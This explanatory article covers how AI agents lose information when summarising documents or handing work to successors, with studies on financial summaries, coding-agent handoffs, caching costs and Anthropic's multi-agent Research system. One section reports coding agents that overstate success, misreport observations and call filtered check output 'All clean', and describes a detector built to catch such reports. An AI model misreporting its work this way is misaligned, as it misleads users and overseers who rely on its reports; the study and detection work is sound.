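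Qualifiers also disappear in other fields. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) counted expressions of uncertainty in transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos before and after compression. Conversational hedges tended to become rarer. Formal ones became somewhat more common, but not enough to offset the loss.

### Checking the source where two summaries disagree

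Lee and colleagues' remedy, Agentic Context Compression, is a form of selective verification that uses disagreement between two summaries to decide which parts of the source to reread. One of their logged cases, an earnings call by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, shows how it works.

First, two models, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each summarise the document using the prompt that asks for qualifiers. On the Lockheed call, managers called Golden Dome, a planned American missile-defence system, an opportunity they couldn't yet quantify. They also took charges for losses on older helicopter and missile programmes and warned that they couldn't guarantee there would be no more. The GPT summary presented munitions and Golden Dome as the main new source of growth and left out the warning. The DeepSeek summary included the warning and the point that nobody could quantify Golden Dome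 until its design and budget were settled.

Next, an auditing agent compares the summaries to look for claims on which they differ. The document isn't in the agent's context, but the agent has three tools to get its length, search it for a word or phrase, and open a short passage around a match. In this case, it could search for "Golden Dome" and read what the managers had said. It must make at least four such checks before deciding.

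The auditing agent marks each claim it checks as supported, unclear or overclaiming. For each important passage it found, it also marks whether each summary covers it fully, partly or not at all. It then chooses the summary with the lower risk of overclaiming, or the one that covers more if the risks are about equal. For the Lockheed call, it chose DeepSeek's summary. The Gemini decision model gave a neutral verdict when it used the full call or DeepSeek's summary, but a bullish one when it used GPT's. The auditing agent did not have access to these verdicts when it chose.

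The agent must then pass on the chosen summary word for word, without correcting it or adding a line from the other one. This way, every sentence the decision model reads comes from a model that had the whole document in context. Although the agent has read the passages needed to make a correction, it has read only fragments of the document, and its edited version would be a third summary that nobody had checked. Adding a warning to a list of exactly 20 bullets would also mean cutting something else.

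The merged summaries in the table above are an example of rewriting, though they don't directly test the ban on editing. A model combined two plain summaries without access to the source, and the result flipped 25.6% of decisions on filings, compared with 19.5% for the audited choice. But the audited method also started from better summaries and checked them against the document, so the ban may have contributed little to the difference.

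Selection fails when both summaries leave out the same warning. The summaries don't disagree about it, so the agent has no reason to search for it, and even if the agent found the warning by chance, it couldn't put it back. Using models from two different companies makes shared omissions less likely, but both models get the same prompt and the same 20-bullet limit.

### How much the audit added

Most of the improvement on filings came before the audit. Lee and colleagues compared the methods document by document and calculated 95% intervals by resampling the documents. The table gives changes in the flip rate in percentage points, with an asterisk where the interval excludes zero.

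| Comparison | Filings, Gemini | Filings, Haiku | Calls, Gemini | Calls, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From plain summary to one that keeps qualifiers | −11.7* | −8.8* | −1.7 | −4.0 |
| From that summary to the audited choice | −1.0 | −2.4 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| From plain summary to audited choice | −12.7* | −11.2* | −5.4* | −4.7 |

Better instructions account for about six-sevenths of the gain on filings. The audit's contribution is never clearly different from zero. On calls, only one of the two decision models does clearly better with the whole method than with a plain summary.

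The audit looks better in a different comparison. Lee and colleagues used the Gemini decision model, kept the same two candidate summaries for each document, and changed only the method of choosing between them.

| Rule for choosing | Filings flipped | Calls flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Always GPT's summary | 21.3% | 21.5% |
| Always DeepSeek's summary | 20.3% | 22.6% |
| One at random | 22.3% | 22.2% |
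| The audited choice | 20.3% | 18.5% |

On calls, the audit beat both fixed rules and was significantly better than choosing at random, by 3.7 points, or about 11 of the 297 calls. On filings, it did exactly as well as always taking DeepSeek's summary. Nobody would have known in advance that DeepSeek's summaries were better for filings and GPT's for calls, so an audit that matches the better writer has some value. But for filings, a developer could get the same result by testing both writers once and keeping the better one.

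The same pattern appeared when Lee and colleagues kept the summaries and gave the Gemini model five possible labels instead of three. On filings, the qualifier-keeping summary flipped fewer decisions than the audited choice (18.7% against 21.3%). On calls, it flipped 30.7%, the same as the plain summary, while the audited choice flipped 23.3%. The audit therefore seems to help where better instructions don't. Better instructions may not have helped on calls because calls lost less context to begin with, which left less to restore.

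About a fifth of decisions still flipped after the audit. The flip rate on filings, minus the 7 points that rereading alone produces, fell from 24.5 points with a plain summary to 12.5 with the audited choice. This is a reduction of about half, and most of it came from the prompt alone.

The audit uses more tokens than a single summary, and how much this matters depends on how often agents reuse the result. If 250 words are 4% of a document, the document has about 6,000 words, or 8,000 tokens. One summary requires reading 8,000 tokens, and two require 16,000. If the auditing agent makes eight calls with 2,500 tokens in context each time, it reads another 20,000, which brings the total to 36,000, or four and a half times as many as one summary. Each decision made from the summary instead of the document saves about 7,650 tokens, so a single summary has saved more tokens than it used by the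 second decision, and an audited one by the fifth. The number and size of the auditing calls are assumptions, and fees for the text that models write would add a little. Lee and colleagues argue that the extra cost is small compared with that of acting on a distorted summary, which is plausible for a large investment. For filings, though, a longer prompt provides most of the benefit.

All the models in these tests were small or cheap, and the results may not carry over to stronger ones. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that some drastic ways of shortening an agent's history, such as having a smaller model summarise it, lowered certain models' scores by up to 20 points on a test of replicating research papers but did not affect others.

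### Whether the full document gives the right answer

A low flip rate means that the summary usually leads to the same decision as the document, but that decision may still be bad. Lee and colleagues note that they didn't use human analysts as a standard, and their main experiment didn't compare the decisions with how the shares later performed.

They compared original disclosures, plain summaries and audited summaries in a commercial forecasting product for institutional investors, using filings and other disclosures from the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. They measured how closely the product's ranking of shares by predicted return matched the ranking by actual return (the rank correlation). With audited summaries, the correlation was 8.3% higher than with the original disclosures and 23.8% higher than with plain summaries, so plain summaries scored about an eighth below the originals.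 These are relative differences, given without the underlying correlations or any margin of error, and three quarters is a short period in a stock market.

Unlike the experiment, the product sends a summary to the audit only if the summary changes the decision that the source supports, and it keeps the original disclosure if the audit can't resolve the difference. This makes flips much easier to avoid. They fell by 59.5% compared with plain summaries, against 38% on filings in the experiment. But someone must first make the decision from the full document to know whether the summary changes it, so the audit can only save other agents from reading the full document when they use the summary later.

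A summary could lead to better forecasts than the text it summarises, and earlier research also suggests that shortening can help. According to *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024), Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev found that GPT-3.5's summaries of filings and call transcripts were richer in information, and that bloated originals could slow the market's response to news.

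A possible explanation is that models don't make full use of what they read. In *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a preliminary draft, the finance researchers Liu and Liu (neither is the Liu of the hidden-rules games) inserted one worrying paragraph, such as a warning that the company was close to breaching the terms of a loan, into condensed annual reports from twelve companies. They measured how much it changed the model's judgement compared with the average for five neutral paragraphs of the same length in the same place. Then they padded the report with unrelated accounting and legal text, which added surrounding material without changing any facts about the company.

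In a 2,000-token report, the paragraph raised the probability that a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model would recommend selling by 3.2 percentage points. The effect fell to 0.5 points at 8,000 tokens and 0.4 at 128,000, no larger than that of an irrelevant paragraph. Yet when Liu and Liu asked the model directly about the risk, it gave the right facts for all twelve companies at every length. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the two decision models in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, also gave the paragraph much less weight in long reports. The paragraph's influence fell from 16.5 points at 2,000 tokens to 2.9 at 128,000, where Gemini, unlike the Qwen model, could find the facts for only seven of the twelve companies.

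This makes the flip rate harder to interpret. Suppose a decision model reads a full filing and overlooks a loan problem on page 30. A summary that leaves out the problem will lead to the same decision and count as faithful. A summary that puts it in the first bullet may change the decision and count as a failure, even though it pointed the model to something it should have considered. Lee and colleagues used documents far shorter than 128,000 tokens, probably around 8,000, so the problem is likely milder in their results. In the strongest commercial model that Liu and Liu tested, the paragraph kept about 60% of its influence at that length.

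Keeping the source in view is therefore not enough to make a model act on it, and a summary can reduce the source's influence further. When the Qwen model took general notes on each part of a report and decided from the notes, the paragraph had no influence on the decision, whatever the report's length. Even at 2,000 tokens, when the whole report fitted into a single part, the notes omitted the paragraph's facts in all 24 cases. The model had filled the limited space for notes with revenue, expenses and cash from the start of the report.

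Repeating the paragraph verbatim just before the decision didn't help much either. At 128,000 tokens, the effect was 1.3 points, which is within noise. At the same length, the effect rose to 8.5 points when the researchers asked the model what the report said about that particular risk and placed its short answer before the decision, keeping the full report in context. In a matched comparison, an answer the researchers had written from the same facts worked equally well, so the model didn't need to write its own. On twelve complete annual reports with the paragraph inserted, the same method raised the effect from about zero to 4.3 points.

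In the short reports, where the model already took the paragraph into account, asking about the risk first roughly quadrupled the paragraph's influence, from 3.2 to 12.6 points. Nobody knows whether the larger figure is closer to what the risk deserved. The method also depends on someone knowing which risk to ask about. Comparing two summaries, as Lee and colleagues do, can find such questions without knowing the answer in advance, as long as at least one summary mentions the risk.

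## Coding agents that take over unfinished work

Unlike a model that judges a company from a summary, a coding agent can look up much of what a handoff left out, because the program it is repairing is still on disk. A poor handoff therefore adds work as well as reducing accuracy. KC and Budathoki (2026) measured both effects in *Handoff Debt* by interrupting agents partway through repairs and giving the unfinished work to successors.

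The repair tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports and requests from open-source projects. Each task has a repository (the folder of files that makes up the program) and hidden tests that determine whether a repair works. KC and Budathoki took 75 tasks that would take a professional between 15 minutes and four hours, and had the open model Qwen3.6-27B start on each. Following a fixed rule, they interrupted it after its first change to the program's code, after the first test or build result that followed, and after its first change in response to a failure. All 75 runs reached the first two points, but only 31 reached the third, making 181 interruptions in all.

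At each interruption, the software froze the repository. A successor then received the frozen files, the original task and one of four kinds of handoff:

- **Repository only:** nothing further.
- **Record:** Qwen's full log up to that point.
- **Summary notes:** a free-form account of up to 1,600 tokens, which Qwen wrote from the log.
- **Structured notes:** a form with fixed fields. Software filled in some of them, such as the changed files and the latest test command, and Qwen filled in others, such as what remained uncertain and what to do next.

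All successors also read the same instruction to treat any handoff text as history and check it against the repository. Apart from chance, two runs from the same interruption therefore differ only in the handoff text. The notes came straight from the log, so they avoid the losses that build up when agents repeatedly write notes from earlier notes.

Each successor ran only once per interruption and kind of handoff, so chance still affects the results. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran the same agents four times on the same tasks and found that the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. A single case is therefore weak evidence, but averages over 181 pairs are much steadier. When KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the interruptions three times each, they found similar savings.

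### Much less work, and sometimes more solutions

The successors were Qwen itself, Google's Gemma-4-31B and Mistral's Devstral Small 2. An event in the table is one action by the agent or one output it received. Prompt tokens count everything the model read during the takeover, including text it read many times. The event and token counts are medians.

| Successor | Handoff | Solved | Events | Prompt tokens |
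|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Repository only | 46.4% | 99 | 1,630,000 |
| Qwen | Record | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
| Qwen | Summary notes | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| Qwen | Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |
| Gemma | Repository only | 42.5% | 49 | 738,000 |
| Gemma | Record | 49.2% | 21 | 300,000 |
| Gemma | Summary notes | 44.2% | 33 | 319,000 |
| Gemma | Structured notes | 43.6% | 39 | 317,000 |
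| Devstral | Repository only | 34.3% | 175 | 3,940,000 |
| Devstral | Record | 49.2% | 73 | 1,660,000 |
| Devstral | Summary notes | 43.6% | 123 | 2,300,000 |
| Devstral | Structured notes | 44.8% | 125 | 2,300,000 |

Each of the three handoff texts cut prompt tokens by at least 42%, and the 95% intervals for the reduction in events exclude zero in all nine comparisons. These intervals are probably a little too narrow, because they treat interruptions of the same task as independent. The record also led to fewer events than the repository alone in all nine pairings of first agent and successor, including those where Gemma or Devstral did the first part of the work.

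The gains in solved tasks are less certain, and they come from different kinds of task. Qwen had already solved the problem at 61 of the 181 interruptions, so the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. The work was unfinished at 110, and at the other ten Qwen had broken something that used to work. The next table gives the change in the number of solved tasks relative to repository only, calculated from each group's rates. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the handoff text had no effect.

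| Successor and handoff | Unfinished (110) | Already solved (61) | Broken (10) | Total change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, record | +4 | +3 | +4 | +11 | 0.035 |
| Qwen, summary notes | +5 | +2 | +2 | +9 | 0.093 |
| Qwen, structured notes | +3 | +4 | +1 | +8 | 0.134 |
| Gemma, record | +7 | +1 | +4 | +12 | 0.029 |
| Gemma, summary notes | −2 | +2 | +3 | +3 | 0.678 |
| Gemma, structured notes | −1 | +2 | +1 | +2 | 0.815 |
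| Devstral, record | +12 | +11 | +4 | +27 | below 0.001 |
| Devstral, summary notes | +3 | +13 | +1 | +17 | 0.005 |
| Devstral, structured notes | +8 | +10 | +1 | +19 | below 0.001 |

At the usual 0.05 threshold, the record produced significant gains for all three successors, while notes did so only for Devstral. KC and Budathoki did not correct for making nine comparisons. With a standard correction (Holm's), only the three Devstral gains remain significant. Devstral also found ten more solutions with the record than with summary notes, but this difference may partly be luck, because KC and Budathoki tested each handoff only against the repository alone.

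Devstral gained so much partly because it did so badly with the repository alone. Of the 61 repairs that were already finished, it broke 14. It solved 62 tasks in total, only one more than if it had left every repository untouched. With summary notes it broke only one finished repair, which accounts for most of the notes' benefit. The record did more to help it finish incomplete work.

The record also helped more once it contained test results. With Qwen as the successor, it added one solution across the 75 interruptions after a first edit, but six across the 75 after a first test result. Devstral's gains rose from eight to 13 in the same comparison, while Gemma's stayed at five. A changed file shows the successor what the first agent did, but not which test failed or why the agent chose that change.

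### Why a long start can use fewer tokens

The median opening prompt was 87,000 characters long with the record, about 10,000 with notes, and 7,200 with the repository alone. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rough rate of four characters per token, so the opening prompt is about 22,000 tokens with the record and 1,800 with the repository alone. A successor with the record rereads the whole prompt at every call, but it makes far fewer calls, and the calls it avoids are the late ones, when the conversation is longest.

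Suppose the opening prompt has $s$ tokens, each call adds $g$ more, and the run takes $n$ calls. The model then reads

$$T=ns+g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. If one call accounts for two events, Qwen made about 50 calls from the repository alone and 20 with the record. Setting $g$ to 1,250, which fits the first of these totals, gives

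$$\begin{aligned}50\times1{,}800+1{,}250\times1{,}225&\approx1{,}620{,}000\\20\times22{,}000+1{,}250\times190&\approx680{,}000\end{aligned}$$

The measured figures were 1,630,000 and 811,000. Carrying the record through 20 calls adds about 400,000 tokens, but avoiding 30 late calls saves about 1.3 million.

The same calculation explains why Qwen used fewer tokens with summary notes and Devstral used fewer with the record. Qwen made only about six fewer calls with the record than with notes, too few to offset the tokens used to reread the record on every call. Devstral made 25 fewer calls in runs that were already long, which saved more tokens than the rereading added. Gemma needed only about ten calls with the record, so rereading it added few tokens and the totals were nearly equal.

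The best choice also depends on which agent produced the record. Devstral's records are longer than Qwen's, and a Devstral agent that took over from another Devstral agent used 2.76 million tokens with the record and 2.51 million with summary notes. A developer would need to test a particular pair of agents before choosing.

### What the tokens cost

Token totals exaggerate the difference in price because of prompt caching. Each call repeats the earlier conversation, but the provider can store its processing of that text and charge much less when the model reads it again. Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide for its coding agent, Claude Code, explains that the new prompt must match the stored one exactly from the beginning, so a change near the start forces the model to process everything after it again.

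In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens for ordinary input, $5 for input also stored for five minutes, $0.20 for rereading stored input, and $20 for output. The table below applies these prices to the Qwen takeovers. It assumes that Opus would have made as many calls as Qwen did, with the same amount of text, that the conversation grew evenly, that each call produced 300 tokens of output, and that stored text never expired. KC and Budathoki ran Qwen on their own machines, so the costs in the table are hypothetical.

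If the prompt grows by the same amount at each step, the length of the last prompt is twice the average length minus the length of the first. Each token in the last prompt was new once, and the rest of the input was tokens the agent had already read.

| | Repository only | Record | Summary notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls (half the events) | 49.5 | 20.5 | 26.5 |
| New input tokens | 64,000 | 57,000 | 43,000 |
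| Reread tokens | 1,566,000 | 754,000 | 559,000 |
| New input, at $5 per million | $0.32 | $0.29 | $0.22 |
| Rereading, at $0.20 per million | $0.31 | $0.15 | $0.11 |
| Output, at $20 per million | $0.30 | $0.12 | $0.16 |
| **Total** | **$0.93** | **$0.56** | **$0.49** |
| Total without caching | $6.82 | $3.37 | $2.57 |

Caching shrinks the gap between the record and the notes from 80 cents to seven cents. The totals leave out the cost of writing the notes, as do the study's token counts. A separate call that reads a 20,000-token log and writes 1,600 tokens costs about 11 cents, which raises the total for the notes to $0.60. If the first agent writes the notes while its conversation is still cached, writing them costs about four cents and the total is $0.52. The record and the notes therefore cost about the same for Qwen, and both are far cheaper than the repository alone. For Devstral, the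 same assumptions give $1.74 with the repository alone, $0.88 with the record and $1.18 with summary notes, excluding the cost of writing the notes.

The assumption about expiry matters most in practice. If a test suite runs for six minutes, the stored text expires, and processing its 60,000 tokens again in the next call costs about $0.30, compared with about one cent to reread them from the cache. Anthropic also sells storage for an hour, at $8 per million tokens. Switching models also means processing the text again, because each model has its own cache. A successor can reuse the first agent's cached conversation only if it runs on the same model and continues from the same text.

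Heavy rereading is normal in real work. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites data on 8,058 Claude Code and OpenAI Codex sessions in which 95.6% of input tokens came from the cache, close to the 96% in the repository-only column above. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports a share of 99.3% in a company's records of its Claude Code use, and a resulting saving of 88.6% of the bill.

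### When extra material does not pay for itself

Yang, Dong and colleagues also tested help that looks similar to a record, giving agents up to 14,000 tokens of code that a search program had selected as relevant to the task. The agents issued 18% to 34% fewer commands to read and search files, but their runs cost 33% to 42% more when cached text cost a tenth of the normal price, and they did not solve a measurably larger share of tasks. Random code of the same length did not reduce searching, so the reduction depended on the code's relevance. But agents working without the package never opened about 80% of the code in it, so agents given the package were paying at every call for a lot of code they would not have opened.

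A log from an earlier agent contains what that agent chose to read and try, which may be why it saves more. At the Opus prices, adding 20,000 tokens to a 20-call run costs about 18 cents and each late call costs about two cents, so the log pays for itself if the successor makes about nine fewer calls. With the log, Qwen made 29 fewer calls than with the repository alone, but only six fewer than with summary notes. Devstral's longer runs raise the threshold to ten or eleven calls, and Devstral made 25 fewer with the log than with summary notes.

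A developer might hope to save money by deleting the log once the successor has read it. Caching makes this harder, because everything after the deleted text has to go through the model again. If $c$ is the price of cached input as a share of the normal price, $B$ the number of tokens deleted, $S$ the number that follow them, and $R$ the number of calls still to come, then deletion pays when

$$RcB>(1-c)S.$$

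In an example by Yang, Dong and colleagues, deleting 1,000 tokens with 5,000 after them, at $c=0.1$, saves money only after 45 more calls. Large deletions early in a run save more. Replacing the whole package of code with a list of file locations, at the first edit or the eighth turn, cost about a quarter less than keeping it. Hiding old outputs continually, one at a time, raised costs by 116% for one model and 87% for another. The formula doesn't account for how the agent reacts. Some agents went back for removed text, and their runs grew longer.

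### Work reports that claim more than the agent did

KC and Budathoki's notes came from a model that had the log and was told to prepare a handoff. But a successor often has only the closing report, in which the previous agent tells its user what it has done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines such reports in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents working on public software.

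To estimate how common false or unsupported claims are, the researchers drew 500 conversations at random and took at most one report from each, which left 435 usable reports. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and the agent's tool outputs, and a second checked the result. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Claims that the records couldn't settle were not counted, so the true share may be higher.

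In a separate set of cases, a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong. Yang, He and colleagues sorted 339 such claims into four kinds. Some claims belong to two kinds, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent updated one form and reported all changes in place, but the page's other editing controls were unchanged. |
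| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent added four files to six and reported 14. |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silence without a test that singled it out. |
| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | An agent called a new fix "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the previous version. |

These shares include only errors that users noticed and agents conceded, so the table probably undercounts errors that are harder to spot, such as a wrong explanation of a fix that works.

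In one case of overstated success, an agent had to combine a pull request (a contributor's proposed changes to a project) with newer changes that conflicted with it. The agent combined them, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But when the user looked at the pull request, it still had the same conflicts.

The agent then checked which version the pull request was following. It uploaded its work to a branch (a separate line of changes) with the expected name, but the pull request didn't change. The agent eventually found that the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, while it had uploaded to the main copy. It connected to the contributor's copy, sent the combined changes there and confirmed that the conflicts had gone.

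The agent really had made the changes, run the tests and uploaded the work, but not to the place the user asked for. A successor that inherited "Done, 225 tests pass" would have had no reason to look further. The log would have helped because it contained the address of the upload. The successor would still have had to compare that address with the pull request.

Users in the admitted cases needed an average of 4.3 further messages (median 3) to deal with the problem, and the agents spent an average of 12.7 minutes of recorded time on it (median 5.6).

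Automatic checking against the log worked well. Yang, He and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each with the log, guided by the kinds of error the researchers had found. They tested it on 2,356 claims from the random sample. Of the claims it flagged, the researchers judged 90.9% unfaithful, and it caught 87.0% of all the unfaithful claims. When the same model was given the same logs but only a plain request to find unfaithful claims, the figures were 78.8% and 59.7%.

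These rates imply that about 480 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 63 of those and wrongly flagged about 42 accurate claims, while the plain request missed about 195 and wrongly flagged 78. So access to the log was not enough to find most of the errors reliably. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the list of errors and how much from checking claim by claim. The researchers who defined the errors also supervised the labels.

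### What a successor should reopen

Test output comes first, because so much else in a report rests on it. In another case from SWE-chat, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and kept only the lines containing "Checked". It read "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied" and reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error. A successor that reopened the log would have seen the filter and known that the output established only that the check had run. It would then have needed the exact command to run the full check itself, and KC and Budathoki found that notes sometimes left this command out. (Verifiers that rerun checks come up again in the discussion of which claims to check.)

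The successor should compare the changed files with the original task, since an accurate list of edits may not reveal that a required edit was never made. In the table's example above, the build passed and the form the agent named had changed, but the controls had not. The successor should also confirm where the changes went. It already has the files, so it needs little from the log for this check. The check matters even when the work looks unfinished, as Devstral's 14 spoiled repairs show.

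Failed attempts are the hardest part of an agent's work to reconstruct without the full record, because once the agent has undone a change that didn't work, the repository may contain no trace of it. Bai and colleagues found that the more expensive runs on a task involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, which is the kind of work a successor risks repeating. In one of KC and Budathoki's cases, Qwen completed a repair to the documentation tool Sphinx in 43 events when it had the full record, but failed with either kind of notes and with the repository alone. However, KC and Budathoki also saw successors spend effort separating dead ends from useful evidence in a long log.

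A successor could avoid much of that by starting with notes and opening the log only where it needs to. At the Opus prices, reading a 2,000-token passage costs one cent, plus 0.04 cents for each later call. KC and Budathoki didn't test notes with a pointer to the log, so nobody knows how often their successors would have opened it.

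## Anthropic's Research system: findings stored in files and cited from the documents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends that teams of research agents use something close to notes with a pointer. Its *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the software behind Research, a feature that searches the web and a user's connected accounts and writes a report. A lead agent plans the work and divides it among subagents, which search in parallel, each with its own context. The lead agent writes the report from what the subagents send back, and a citation agent adds the references.

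In the version Anthropic described, Claude Opus 4 led and Claude Sonnet 4 did the searching. On the company's internal test of research questions, this team outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%, though the post doesn't give the underlying scores. The team probably also read far more than Opus 4 did alone. Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically use 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from reading more, which separate contexts make possible. The result doesn't show that a lead agent reasons better from summaries than from sources.

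### One question from start to finish

Suppose a user asks whether a shortage of computer chips will still hold up car production next year. The lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the software cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then writes a task for each subagent. In early versions, these tasks could be as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

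Anthropic later published example prompts from the system, which ArthurChiao's blog reproduces. They include a much more detailed task on the same subject. It tells the subagent to start with the quarterly reports of chipmakers such as TSMC and Intel, to prefer original sources to news aggregators, and to return a "dense report of the facts" with dates and figures.

The subagent searches and opens pages. It is prompted to fetch the complete page when following up a search result, which should prevent the reliance on snippets that Singha Roy and colleagues found in other research agents. In an invented example, the subagent opens a chipmaker's quarterly report and reads that a new plant will reach full output by June if suppliers deliver the remaining equipment on time. The subagent now has the original source in its context, including that condition.

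The subagent then condenses what it has read. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third party's digest of Anthropic's guides, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. Under the prompt, subagents should label predictions as predictions and report conflicts between sources that they can't resolve. A careful subagent would therefore write that the company "expects" full output by June, but it could still leave out the equipment.

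From several such summaries, the lead agent concludes that the shortage should ease by the summer as new plants reach full output. If it notices a gap, it can send out more subagents. Its instructions are to leave primary research to them, though it may run its own searches if a critical question is still open. It writes the report without citations and passes it on.

| Step | Agent | What the agent has in context | Can it change the conclusion? |
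|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Subagent | Web pages and other documents | Only through what it reports |
| Writing | Lead agent | Its plan and the subagents' summaries | Yes |
| Adding citations | Citation agent | The finished report and the documents | No |

The agent that draws the conclusion normally works without the documents. Another agent receives both the documents and the conclusion, but it is not allowed to change any of the conclusion's wording.

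### What a late citation can and can't fix

The citation agent's prompt requires it to add citations and change nothing else in the report, including the spaces. The software then strips out the citations, compares the text with the original and rejects the result if they differ. This keeps an agent that did none of the research from changing the report, much as Lee and colleagues stopped their auditing agent from editing the summary it chose. However, the agent also can't add a condition such as "if the equipment arrives on time", even when it has the quarterly report.

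The agent may cite a document only where it directly supports a claim. In the chip example, it could link the words about new plants to the quarterly report, which mentions the condition of full output by June. Readers who follow the link will find that condition, but those who only notice the link may trust the sentence more than they would without it.

The citation agent might also find a newspaper article in which an analyst predicts that the shortage will ease by the summer. That article directly supports the sentence, so the citation would be correct. But the lead agent based its conclusion on the plants' opening dates. If the equipment is late, that reasoning fails, but the citation will still look sound. Searching for support after the writing can show that somebody else has made the same claim, but it can't fix the lead agent's reasoning.

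If no document supports the sentence, the agent leaves it uncited. A missing citation is a weak warning, because the prompt also includes instructions not to cite everything and to skip common knowledge. An uncited sentence may be obvious or unfounded, and the prompt provides no way for the agent to tell the user or the lead agent which. The prompt also has no instruction to look for evidence against a claim, which one of the agents in the checker by Singha Roy and colleagues does.

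Anthropic used a model to score the reports separately on whether their claims matched the sources, whether the cited sources matched the claims, and whether the sources were of good quality. The post doesn't give the scores. Human testers noticed that early agents tended to choose content farms (sites that mass-produce articles to rank well in searches) over academic papers and other authoritative pages. A citation agent can accurately link a sentence to a content farm, so Anthropic had to address the problem before the citation step, by adding advice on source quality to the prompts.

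One alternative is to cite sources while writing. Anthropic offers developers a citations feature that divides documents into sentences and lets Claude cite the ones that support each claim. Claude needs the documents in its context to do this. In a multi-agent system like Research, the subagents have the documents, so they could attach citations to the findings they send the lead agent. The lead agent could then at least find the supporting sentence in the quarterly report.

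Another approach is to revise the text in response to the check. *Outcomes: agents that verify their own work*, a recipe Anthropic published in May 2026, has one agent draft a research brief with citations. A grader that keeps nothing from earlier rounds opens every link and checks every quotation against a list of criteria, and the writer revises until the brief passes. This should catch invented quotations, but it might miss a quotation cut off just before a condition unless the criteria tell the grader to read the surrounding text.

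### Passing files instead of descriptions

For some results, Anthropic advises developers to let subagents save their work in a file or other outside store and send the lead agent only a reference to it. The lead agent can then forward the reference or include the finished item without copying it. Anthropic argues that this avoids losing information over several stages and saves the tokens that copying would use, but gives no measurements.

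If the lead agent passes on an 8,000-token program in a message, it must write out all 8,000 tokens again, at the higher price providers charge for output, and may introduce an error in any line. Sending a file path instead takes perhaps 20 tokens.

Anthropic recommends the method for structured outputs such as code, reports and charts. It suits code and charts especially well because the subagent made them, so the file is the original and any description of it would be worse. A report on other people's documents is already a summary before the subagent saves it. Storing the report in a file keeps the lead agent from rewording it, but doesn't restore what the subagent left out. In the chip example, the file would preserve "the company expects full output by June". To preserve the condition about the equipment, the subagent would also have to save the page it read, or at least the page's address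 and the relevant passage.

*Build Your Personalized Research Group* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes freephdlabor, a system whose agents communicate mainly through files. It carries out machine-learning projects from the first idea to a written paper. A manager agent calls on specialists for ideas, experiments, writing and review, and all of them can read and write in a shared folder. Their messages contain file paths, with a short summary if needed, and the experiment's data stays unchanged. Without shared files, an agent would have to describe its experiment in prose, and a later agent would have to reconstruct the exact settings from that description.

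In one run, the agents tried to detect phases in the training of a small language model. After the experiments finished, a preparation agent was supposed to gather the material for the writing agent, including a link to the results folder. It created the workspace but not the link, and reported the omission, but the manager called the writing agent anyway. The writing agent looked for the data, tried several workarounds and made placeholder PDFs, which an automatic check on the finished paper rejected. It then reported failure. The manager traced the problem to the missing link and had the preparation agent start again, and the second attempt at the paper succeeded.

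This is a single run, so it illustrates the design without measuring a gain in fidelity. Still, the broken pointer stopped the work, whereas a summary that lacks a result gives the next agent no sign that anything is missing. The check on placeholders mattered too, because without it the writing agent might have delivered a paper with no data behind it. (A pointer that opens the wrong file is harder to notice, as the simulator cases in the next section show.)

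Even in freephdlabor, the writing agent doesn't always work from the originals. The preparation agent uses a model that can read images to describe the important plots, so that the writing agent needn't examine them. If the description leaves out a dip in a curve, the paper may omit it too, even though the image file is still available. Communication through the workspace is "lossless," as Li and colleagues call it, only for the files that the next agent opens.

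### When fifty tokens are enough

Anthropic's later *Building multi-agent systems* argues instead for keeping source material away from an agent. In its example, a customer writes that order 12345 isn't working. A support agent that looks up the order itself gets more than 2,000 tokens of order details, past purchases and shipping information, and has to diagnose the fault with all of it in context. In the recommended design, a separate agent reads the history and gives the support agent only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs, such as the order's status and date.

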